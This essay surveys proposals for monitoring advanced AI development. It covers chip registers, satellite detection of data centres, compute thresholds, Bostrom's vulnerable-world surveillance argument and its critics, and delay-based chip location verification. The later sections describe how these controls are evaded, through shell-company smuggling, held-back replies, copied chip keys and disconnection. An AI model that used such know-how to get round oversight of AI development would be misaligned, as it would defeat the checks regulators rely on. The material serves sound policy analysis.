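# Whether States and the Public Could Monitor Advanced AI

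## What there is to monitor, and who would do it

Monitoring advanced AI means gathering information one might act on about how companies build the most capable AI systems and what people do with them. A little of this already happens. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring large developers to report some things about their models, and independent analysts track the industry's construction in satellite images. Researchers and campaigners have proposed far more monitoring, mostly because they fear harm on a very large scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI, and argues that such shared risks could lead even rival states to cooperate, provided each can check on the other.

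The proposals differ over whether to watch whole populations, computer chips, companies or customers. One way to see what each would involve is to follow a model from the chip factory to the user, asking at every step what trace it leaves and who can see that trace today.

### From the chip factory to the user

The leading models run on specialised chips that very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Sales leave records with the few sellers, and often with banks and customs offices too. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments could have banks flag unusual purchases and compare them with customs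 data. They also list ways to evade this, such as using shell companies or older chips.

Some information about who owns AI chips is public. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. "Compute" means both the calculation that AI needs and the chips that do it. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its ownership data notes that most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, work on chips that belong to somebody else.

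The owners install the chips in data centres, which are hard to hide once they are large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a yardstick for others, draw about 130 megawatts. A big site has cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that combination distinguishes it from a warehouse or a factory on a satellite image. Local permits add further detail. For example, an air-quality permit for the diesel generators gives their number and capacity.

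Private groups can do all this without official powers. Epoch publishes its findings, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a commercial rival, SemiAnalysis, that sells companies a similar analysis. The method is less reliable for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, though they concede that this number comes from a single analysis. Satellite images also don't show what the chips inside are computing, or for whom, since the rental deals are often secret.

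A developer trains a model by passing a vast number of examples through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them to reduce errors. These strengths are numbers called weights, and the finished set of weights makes up the model. The first phase of training, pre-training, uses the most computation. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI and its risks. A second phase, post-training, refines the model with less computation and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

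The usual measure of a training run's scale is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives an upper limit on the model's training compute, since real runs never keep the chips fully busy.

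Training leaves many traces, such as power readings, traffic between chips, software logs, and staff memories, but nearly all of them stay on the premises. The developer holds most of them. Heim and Koessler observe that a cloud company that rents out the chips can measure how much computing a customer does without seeing the model or the data. Everyone else depends largely on leaks, spies, or what the developer and cloud company choose to disclose.

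Training produces a file of model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file requires no permit or large power supply. If someone steals a copy, the developer's security logs may contain the only record of the theft.

Developers can then use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or speed up AI research, before releasing it or instead of releasing it. Outsiders see less of this step than of any other. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast it with a released product, which attracts user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from researchers and competitors. Internal use produces none of these signals, and regulators have no independent way to find out which systems exist. The internal versions may also have fewer safeguards; some companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request.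 Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of each model they use internally, partly in public and partly in private to regulators.

Developers mainly release a model either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping the weights and offering access over the internet. Running a finished model is called inference. When the developer keeps the weights, inference happens on computers it controls, which meter and log the requests. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control, and the developer has no log of that use.

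Agents increasingly do the work. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that pursues a goal with much less human oversight than a chatbot needs. Agents also leave traces on the websites, online shops and code repositories they use, though the owners may not realise that a program left them.

Large buildings and released products are the easiest parts of AI development to monitor today. Training and internal use, which come between them, are the hardest, and much of what people fear from advanced AI would begin during those stages.

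### Objects and monitors

A monitor could watch people in general, hardware, developers or users. The argument for watching people in general is that anybody might one day be able to do great harm with the technology. Monitoring hardware would mean tracking chips from the factory and checking where they are or what they compute. Monitoring developers would cover their tests, their security and their internal use of models. Monitoring users would rely mainly on the logs that AI companies and cloud providers already keep.

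The choice of who monitors is separate from the choice of what to monitor. A national agency can compel answers, but mostly within its own country. An international inspectorate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could check states that do not trust one another, if they gave it access. Private auditors examine a company because it hires them or because a law requires it, while journalists and citizens rely on public or leaked information. Many combinations of monitor and target are possible, and an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, someone who opposes a secret agency reading chat logs may accept volunteers counting cooling fans on satellite photographs.

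A list from July 2025 gives a sense of the range. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, catalogue the tools that governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work, and grade how ready each one is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. About half of the catalogue concerns chips. One group of seven measures covers the monitoring of AI models and of the projects that develop them:

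| Measure | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of capabilities | Developers must disclose what their models can do | High |
| Outside evaluation | Third parties or governments test the models | High |
| Inspection of practices | Inspectors examine safety and security at the developer | Medium |
| In-house auditors | Audit teams work inside the company, as compliance monitors do in finance | Medium |
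| Automated auditors | AI systems watch AI development and could spare private details from human eyes | Low |
| Espionage | Governments apply their existing intelligence methods | High |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders report dangers through protected channels | High |

The grades cover technology only. Espionage is graded "high" because it is already practised, whether or not it would be lawful or wise. Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had a global halt in mind, and they call their assessments preliminary. Their catalogue also includes tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers (high), monitoring researchers' computers (medium), and restricting or monitoring consumer hardware such as gaming chips (low). "Monitoring" therefore covers both a form that a company fills in and the surveillance of named individuals.

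### Why regulators count operations

Nobody can measure an AI model's danger directly, especially before the model exists, so regulators use training compute as a proxy. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

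Heim and Koessler defend the practice with a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, following patterns that researchers call scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker, and people rely on it more widely, so its failures can do more harm. All of these correlations are loose, and the one between capability and harm depends heavily on circumstances, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can absorb an attack.

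The practical advantages probably matter more. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only once it is finished. A cloud provider can confirm the figure. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model. The threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it is expensive. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the chips for a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million.

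Even so, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that need proper testing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) likewise argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and there is no agreement on where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals for international agreements that would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, and the limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

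### What a scheme has to achieve

Nuclear inspection faced the same problem of definition decades ago. In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA figures for four things: what quantity of material is significant, how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, with what probability, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group offered them as provisional guidelines and not as requirements, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts. Baker and colleagues, who examined more than 20 mechanisms for AI, also weighed confidentiality, security, cost and speed of setup. For AI monitoring of any kind, this comes down to five tests:

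- It detects the activity in question, even when somebody is trying to hide it.
- It does so early enough for a response to make a difference.
- It raises few false alarms.
- Its cost to privacy, and to commercial and state secrets, is tolerable.
- Someone has both the authority and the means to act on a finding.

A monitoring scheme detects cheating about as well as its weakest check does, because a sensible cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered. For example, perfect supervision of a country's declared data centres does not help detect one that it conceals.

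The number of false alarms depends on how many lawful sites there are to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 5% of lawful sites, checking those above 10 megawatts would lead to about 17 to 66 pointless investigations, which an inspectorate could perhaps manage, but checking all those above 0.1 megawatts would lead to 500 to 1,500.

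Detection and response are often separate jobs. The IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. A newspaper or public database can expose a data centre but cannot close it.

How hard the tests are depends on what the monitoring is for. Epoch AI's public database is good enough for a government that wants to know how fast AI computing is growing and how much electricity it will need. Epoch built it for roughly this purpose, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists policymakers among the intended readers. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and that its figure for a site's computing power load is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

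*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a ban with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the four. By the arithmetic above, a hundred A100s running at full capacity for a year would reach it. A government enforcing the ban would therefore have to account for nearly every collection of chips that size, and the draft treaty would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Where inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the owners would have to switch them off, and the inspectors (or some other approved mechanism) would have to keep confirming that they are off. The half of the world's capacity missing from Epoch's database matters little for planning, but a government enforcing the ban would have to find it.

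## The case for watching everyone

The most sweeping proposal is preventive surveillance, which means watching a whole population so that the police can stop a forbidden act before anyone finishes it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about how a civilisation could survive the discovery of a technology that made mass destruction easy. AI plays only a small part in his argument.

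### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

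Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imaginary history, a government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would guess the reason and some would talk. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious about the effect would destroy many cities.

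The hypothesis itself is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, which today would be about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

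- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

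Bostrom then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. They differ in who does the damage and why, which affects whether watching individuals would prevent it.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Yes, it may be essential |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Doubtful, and it could make things worse |
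| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | A much worse form of global warming | Mostly where the damaging acts are hard to observe |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated users go ahead by mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Not obviously; more caution might |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could make only one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Civilisation would probably last only a few years if the team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release.

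### Why he settles on policing and world governance

There are in principle four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom considers halting all invention unrealistic and ruinous, but he favours slowing dangerous fields relative to protective ones.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter, which would be at least 8,000 people today. Changing enough people's motives to halve that number would reduce the risk by much less than half, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It could be one, ten or thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. The chance that a group is large enough then grows with the logarithm of its size. The logarithm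 is about 3.9 for 8,000 people and 3.6 for 4,000, so the risk falls by only about 8%. Bostrom's own rough range is 5% to 10%.

Narrower measures also have gaps. Other scientists can rediscover a secret, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. Restricting materials works well against some threats, he says, but not when the ingredients are widely available.

That leaves preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to stop states. Some dangers would require both. If one release of a germ could kill billions, any country that chose not to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if its reason was a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

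### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate. It would work as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.
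2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time.
3. When a program detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest.
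5. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other programs and people monitor the officers.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He also sketches milder versions. In one, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised feed, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of the citizens think it should. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

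He calculates that if the yearly cost fell to around $140 a person, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. The $140 is an illustration, not a forecast. For today's population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, partly offset by lower spending on police, courts and prisons.

Accuracy looks like a bigger problem than price, and Bostrom gives no error rates. False alarms might be manageable at the first stage. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in ten thousand each day, officers would receive about 800,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, some 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them. Missed attacks are more serious. If 8,000 people tried to cause a disaster and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. If each destroyed a city, the harm would be terrible but well short of devastation as Bostrom defines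 it. But a single release of the germ that kills billions would cause devastation, so the panopticon is least dependable against the threats that most justify it.

Bostrom says that feasibility depends on how long an attack with a given technology takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from innocent behaviour. He claims only that a state making full use of existing tools could probably handle a considerable part of the Type 1 range.

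### A conditional claim

Readers often take all this as a recommendation. In April 2019, after Bostrom had presented the idea at a TED conference in Vancouver, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that he had argued for mass surveillance. The article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, also printed his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general capacity to survive black balls would require.

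The misreading is understandable, because the paper's policy summary states flatly that such a capacity would need worldwide surveillance in real time, and the conditions are easy to miss. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. General protection would require surveillance of everyone, but he accepts that narrower measures could give partial protection with less burden. For biotechnology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored firms that make DNA to order. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning a real reason that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

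He names several of those other reasons himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He says little more about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that the dangers are minor.

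One part of Bostrom's argument does bear on the present. He argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view to start building a monitoring system, because the warning might be only hours or days and a reliable system would take many years to build. A state could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. To reduce the risk, he would require several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and would show each decision-maker only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

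### Whether the urn holds a black ball

The strength of Bostrom's reason depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He doubts that anyone can test either in the usual way, since both concern all possible future technologies. In his experience, physicists and chemists find a black ball easier to imagine than economists do, because their training has shown them that simple rules can produce shocking results.

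Nielsen takes the possibility seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a fire that the atmosphere would sustain. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

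Even so, he would consider the panopticon only if the hypothesis were very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology were imminent. Bostrom's point about timing is a direct answer to this, since by then it might be too late to build one. But the same point counts against building one early, because a society may get no more warning of its surveillance system falling into the wrong hands than of a black ball.

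*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before they are invented. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as close to a random draw from an urn. He compares the mapping to the work of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part because he knows what each group of parts does and how it tends to fail. Bostrom had already conceded that there may be clues to which technologies are dangerous. But he cautions that risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can spread dangerous knowledge. A good map of dangerous technologies would also interest the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would act to destroy civilization.

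Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after her suffering in the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and if Bostrom is right about the orders of magnitude, the effect is modest. Doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 would raise the risk by about 8%, for the same reason that halving it lowers the risk so little. Ćirković presents both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it.

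### Who would hold the controls

A harder objection to answer is that watching everyone could itself lead to a permanent disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften or collapse partly because leaders die and their successors change course, and partly because freer and richer countries offer a comparison. Better surveillance would help rulers find dissenters early and choose loyal successors, and a world government would remove the comparison. Caplan wrote a decade before Bostrom's paper, but the combination he feared most, better surveillance and world government, is close to what Bostrom says a vulnerable world would need.

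By Bostrom's own standards, this outcome could be worse than the one he wants to prevent. He told UnHerd that existential risk includes humanity becoming permanently locked in as well as literal extinction, and the panopticon might lock humanity in that way. His hypothesis sets a much lower threshold for devastation, and a world that had lost 15% of its people could recover.

Bostrom answers that a careful project started in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny by forestalling a cruder one started in a panic. He adds that even if the danger did rise, general protection against Type 1 threats might be worth it. Either could be right, but he doesn't estimate the chance of a black ball or of a lasting tyranny, so his answers show only that the objection isn't decisive.

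The argument also assumes that the people in charge would use the system as intended. States have often pursued weapons of mass destruction themselves, and a panopticon would give them no reason to stop. Anyone determined to do great harm would also have a strong motive to get a job at a monitoring station. In Bostrom's version, the officers are themselves watched by software and other people, which helps against a rogue employee but much less against a government.

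Nielsen thinks better design might deal with some of this. He asks whether anyone could build "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while suppressing catastrophic risks. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof only where it applies. He is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since most surveillance so far has had little outside oversight and has rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He cites as a precedent David Brin's idea that people under surveillance should be able to watch those watching them. But Nielsen offers no design and says producing one would take extensive work.

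### Where AI fits

Proposals to monitor AI research are older than Bostrom's paper. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed ideas for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide range of fields. They considered regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term, along with technical measures such as confining an AGI or building it only to answer questions. For the long term, they preferred AI that learns human values or has a human-like design.

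They cite a 2012 paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman AI with access to worldwide surveillance that would hold back more dangerous technology until people understood it better. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not single out the Nanny as one of the most promising responses. An obvious difficulty is that its builders would need to make a powerful AI trustworthy before they had the understanding that the Nanny was meant to give people time to develop. Nielsen would instead develop trustworthy surveillance first, with safe superintelligence as a consequence. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and that provably safe AI does not stop bad actors from building unsafe AI.

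In Bostrom's paper, AI is mainly the software that reviews the surveillance feeds. It appears as a danger in a list of technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to use them destructively, and in a note about a race to build superintelligence. The leader in such a race might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. Both are Type 2a dangers, which Bostrom doubts domestic surveillance would help prevent. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would worsen conflict between states.

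Freedom tags would reveal a good deal about AI development, since they would record whatever researchers typed and saw on their screens. Monitoring the researchers' own computers, one of the measures in Barnett and colleagues' catalogue, would reveal much of the same information without involving everybody else. Neither measure would stop a government that wanted its own developers to win the race. Bostrom's remedy for Type 2a dangers is an enforceable agreement between states, which in his nuclear example includes weapons inspections as intrusive as necessary.

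Other AI risks resemble his remaining types, although he doesn't classify them. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a gradual route to disaster in which employers automate one job after another to save money, until people can no longer easily replace the machines that make the decisions. That looks like Type 2b, and since the automation happens in the open, cameras on everyone would add little. If a developer released a system that everyone wrongly believed to be safe, that would be closer to Type 0, and testing the system would help more than watching the public.

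The case for universal surveillance applies to AI most directly if a model could guide almost anyone through making a weapon such as the germ that kills billions, which would be a Type 1 danger. Even then, Bostrom's reasoning supports watching everyone only if narrower controls fail, as they do when the ingredients are everywhere. The most capable AI currently depends on specialised chips in conspicuous buildings, so it is much more like enriched uranium, or the DNA that he would have a few closely monitored firms supply, than like glass and batteries. His argument would support watching everyone because of AI if people could build or run a catastrophic model on ordinary computers and no defence against its use were good enough.

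## The case for watching the chips instead of the people

Training the most capable models takes hardware that few people own and almost nobody can make. A government that could track this hardware would have little reason to monitor what everyone else does on their laptops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, bases its verification on this idea. Frontier development takes thousands of chips, and even 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

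Chips are also easy to count. According to Epoch AI's figures, there are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, or one for every 400 people. A register of them would list serial numbers, addresses and company names, and would not need to record anyone's conversations or movements.

Few firms make the chips, so a government has few sellers to watch. But a seller can still be wrong about who is buying. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

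### Registers, declarations and inspections

A chip register would list each chip's owner and address and be updated at every resale. No such list exists for American exports. The US Commerce Department runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale abroad.

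A register that relies on owners' declarations would miss the most common form of smuggling, which Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, and someone relabels them and ships them to China. The company then disappears, but the register would still list the chips in the country that imported them.

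If owners had to report how many chips each data centre holds, investigators could check the total against the number sold minus the number scrapped. A shortfall would give them a place to start. Electricity records and satellite images can then help to find large undeclared sites. Satellites would not pick out a site with only 16 H100s, which at the rate of power use given earlier draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

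A chip can also stay where its owner declared it and still serve a forbidden customer over the internet. Know-your-customer rules address this by requiring sellers of computing power to identify their buyers. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule of this kind in November 2026, after Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, reports that cloud companies across Asia have 90 days to prove that restricted firms cannot use their American hardware. Nvidia's earlier policy refused only customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

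Checks on cloud customers extend hardware monitoring to users, though at this scale the users are mostly businesses. These checks have the same weakness as the register, because a customer can also be a shell company. They also cost the sellers business. When American officials were drafting terms for chip exports to China in January 2026, Nvidia's general counsel called a requirement to know the cloud customers a deal-killer, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia also wanted officials to vet only buyers of tens of thousands of chips, while the draft set the threshold at a few thousand.

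Inspectors can settle many of these doubts by visiting a site and reading serial numbers, but it matters how much warning they give. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the American bill should require random audits, as in nuclear inspection, rather than "periodic" ones. An owner with notice could move illegal chips out, or borrow chips to replace those already sold, although the serial numbers should expose borrowed ones. Staffing is the larger problem, because the BIS, which Transformer describes as extremely short of resources, cannot visit every foreign data centre often. It needs a way to decide which ones to visit without using much staff time.

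### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is meant to provide that. GPS is little use for it, because the signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading method instead times how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
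3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

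The chip may be much nearer than that, because bends in the cable, waits at routers and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay. An owner can make a chip look farther away by holding back the reply. To make it look nearer, the owner would have to send the reply before the question arrived, which the unpredictable number prevents, or use a faster link than the inspector assumed. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would use that speed and conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

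A server in a Kuala Lumpur data centre can check whether a chip sold to that centre is still there by timing the chip's answers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip smuggled there would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer over fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. But an answer after 40 milliseconds doesn't prove smuggling, because a congested network in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay. Since the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't prove that it has been moved, it suits export control if the law puts the burden of proof on owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents accurate location reports as evidence that owners could offer to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

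Sites near a forbidden border need landmark servers close by. If the border is 150 km away, a server next to the site must receive the chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is across the border. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The software is cheaper. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommends combining it with a central chip registry. A demonstration on H100s, using servers rented from Google, has already worked.

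The method fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key. A smuggler could then put the key in an ordinary computer beside the landmark and have it answer while the chip runs in another country. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying a chip by measurable quirks in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

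People disagree about how much this weakness matters. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technology brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that anyone filling a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is a good answer for commercial smugglers, but a weaker one for a government, which could afford the laboratory work if it recovered chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

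A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the landmark. The lost connection might prompt an inspection, but it would not stop the chip from working or reveal what it was computing.

### A treaty to account for nearly every chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines all these tools for a much larger aim: halting progress, possibly for decades, towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Neither would gain much by stopping alone. The proposal estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

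The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would apply well below today's frontier. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, but nobody could train another like it, because it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The stated reason for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

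Owners would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities, except for groups of up to 16 H100s or the equivalent. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the threshold for the ban in about two years. The exemption therefore leaves some room for cheating on small runs but very little on large ones.

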